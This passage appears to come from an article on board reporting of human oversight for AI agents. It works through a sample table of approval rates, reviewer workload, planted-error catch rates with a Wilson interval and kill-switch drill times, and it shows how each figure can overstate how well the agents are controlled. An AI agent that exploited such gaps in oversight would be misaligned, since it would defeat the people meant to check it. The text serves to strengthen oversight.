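Suppose a company runs 50 agents during office hours, and one person at a time reviews the agents' requests. Its quarterly report could state that all high-risk agent actions have a human in the loop, or it could contain this table.

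| Measure | July to September | Management's response |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions held for approval | 4,940 of 5,200 (95%) | The other 260 went through a file-sharing tool added in August, now blocked |
| Requests per reviewer-hour | 9.5 on average, 41 in the busiest hour | Second reviewer at month-end |
| Median review time | 2 minutes 40 seconds, but under 8 seconds for one request in ten | Internal audit will re-read 100 of the fastest |
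| Planted errors caught | 30 of 40 (75%, with a 95% interval of about 60 to 86%) | Show old and new bank details side by side, then retest |
| Time to stop all agents | 11 minutes in an unannounced drill | Connect the last two agents to the central switch |

The first row alone shows that the one-sentence version would have been false. The report should also name the executive responsible for each row.

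For the planted errors, internal audit slips 40 wrong requests into the queue over the quarter, such as a payment to an altered account number, and arranges for the software to block them even if the reviewer approves. She catches 30. Her true catch rate could be higher or lower than 75%, because 40 is a small sample. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

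Here p is 0.75, n is 40 and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, which gives a range of 59.8% to 85.8%. If the company repeated the test many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate.

Directors can combine two of the rows. If harmful actions are equally common among held and unheld actions, the company stops 95% × 75%, or 71%, of harmful irreversible actions. If one irreversible action in a hundred is harmful, there are 52 harmful ones in the quarter, and about 15 get through. The interval for the catch rate gives a range of 10 to 22. A board can decide whether to accept 15 such actions a quarter, which it could not do without a number.

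### How each number can mislead

The share of irreversible actions held for approval depends on who decides what is irreversible. A manager can raise it from 95% to 100% by reclassifying the file-sharing tool as reversible, with no change in what the agents do. Actions that the software never logged are missing from both the 4,940 held and the 5,200 total. An outside check of the classification and a search for agents that aren't on the company's list would guard against both problems.

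An hourly average doesn't show how busy the worst hours were. At 9.5 requests an hour, the reviewer had more than six minutes for each, but in the busiest hour she had 88 seconds. The average is also accurate only if she spent every rostered hour reviewing. If she spent half of those hours in meetings, the real load was twice as high.

The median review time would still be 2 minutes 40 seconds if the reviewer had approved 49% of the requests in two seconds each, so the table also gives the share of very short reviews. Long review times are little evidence of careful review, as with the insurers' doctors.

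The catch rate is the most informative row and the easiest to inflate. Internal audit can plant only errors that it has thought of, and crude ones are easy to catch. The 75% might mean that the reviewer caught all 20 wrong amounts but only 10 of the 20 altered bank accounts. She would then be missing half of the frauds, with a plausible range of 30 to 70%. Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests, or warn each other when one arrives. The report also needs a figure for harmless requests that the reviewer refused.

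Small tests are also unreliable for tracking trends. If she catches 34 of 40 planted errors the next quarter, the rate rises from 75% to 85%, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. To measure the rate to within about five percentage points, the company would have to plant nearly 290 errors. It could spread them over a year or pool the results of several reviewers, but it would then notice changes later.

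The 11 minutes needed to stop every agent are counted from the decision to stop them. At 20 actions an hour each, the 50 agents would take fewer than 200 further actions in that time, but the figure leaves out how long staff take to notice a problem. OpenAI needed nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, so a faster switch would have made little difference there. The drill should therefore begin with a planted sign of trouble and also measure how long staff take to notice it. It should include agents that run on suppliers' systems, which the company's own switch may not reach.

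The table deliberately omits one popular measure, how often reviewers intervene. The KPMG partner recommends tracking it, and it can show a manager which reviewers need help. As a measure of safety, however, it has the same defect as the loan officer's two reversals a day, because a low rate can mean either good software or an inattentive reviewer.

Directors who receive the 75% catch rate, ask for the better screen and check the next test have evidence of a good-faith effort. The Blue Bell directors were sued because, according to the complaint, they had no regular reporting on their most important risk. A company's lawyers may still prefer that nobody writes any of this down, since a record that reviewers miss a quarter of planted errors could help someone who sues after a real one, and the directors couldn't later claim that they weren't warned. But directors who know the catch rate would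 also know not to let the annual report claim that human review "ensures" the accuracy of the agents' payments.
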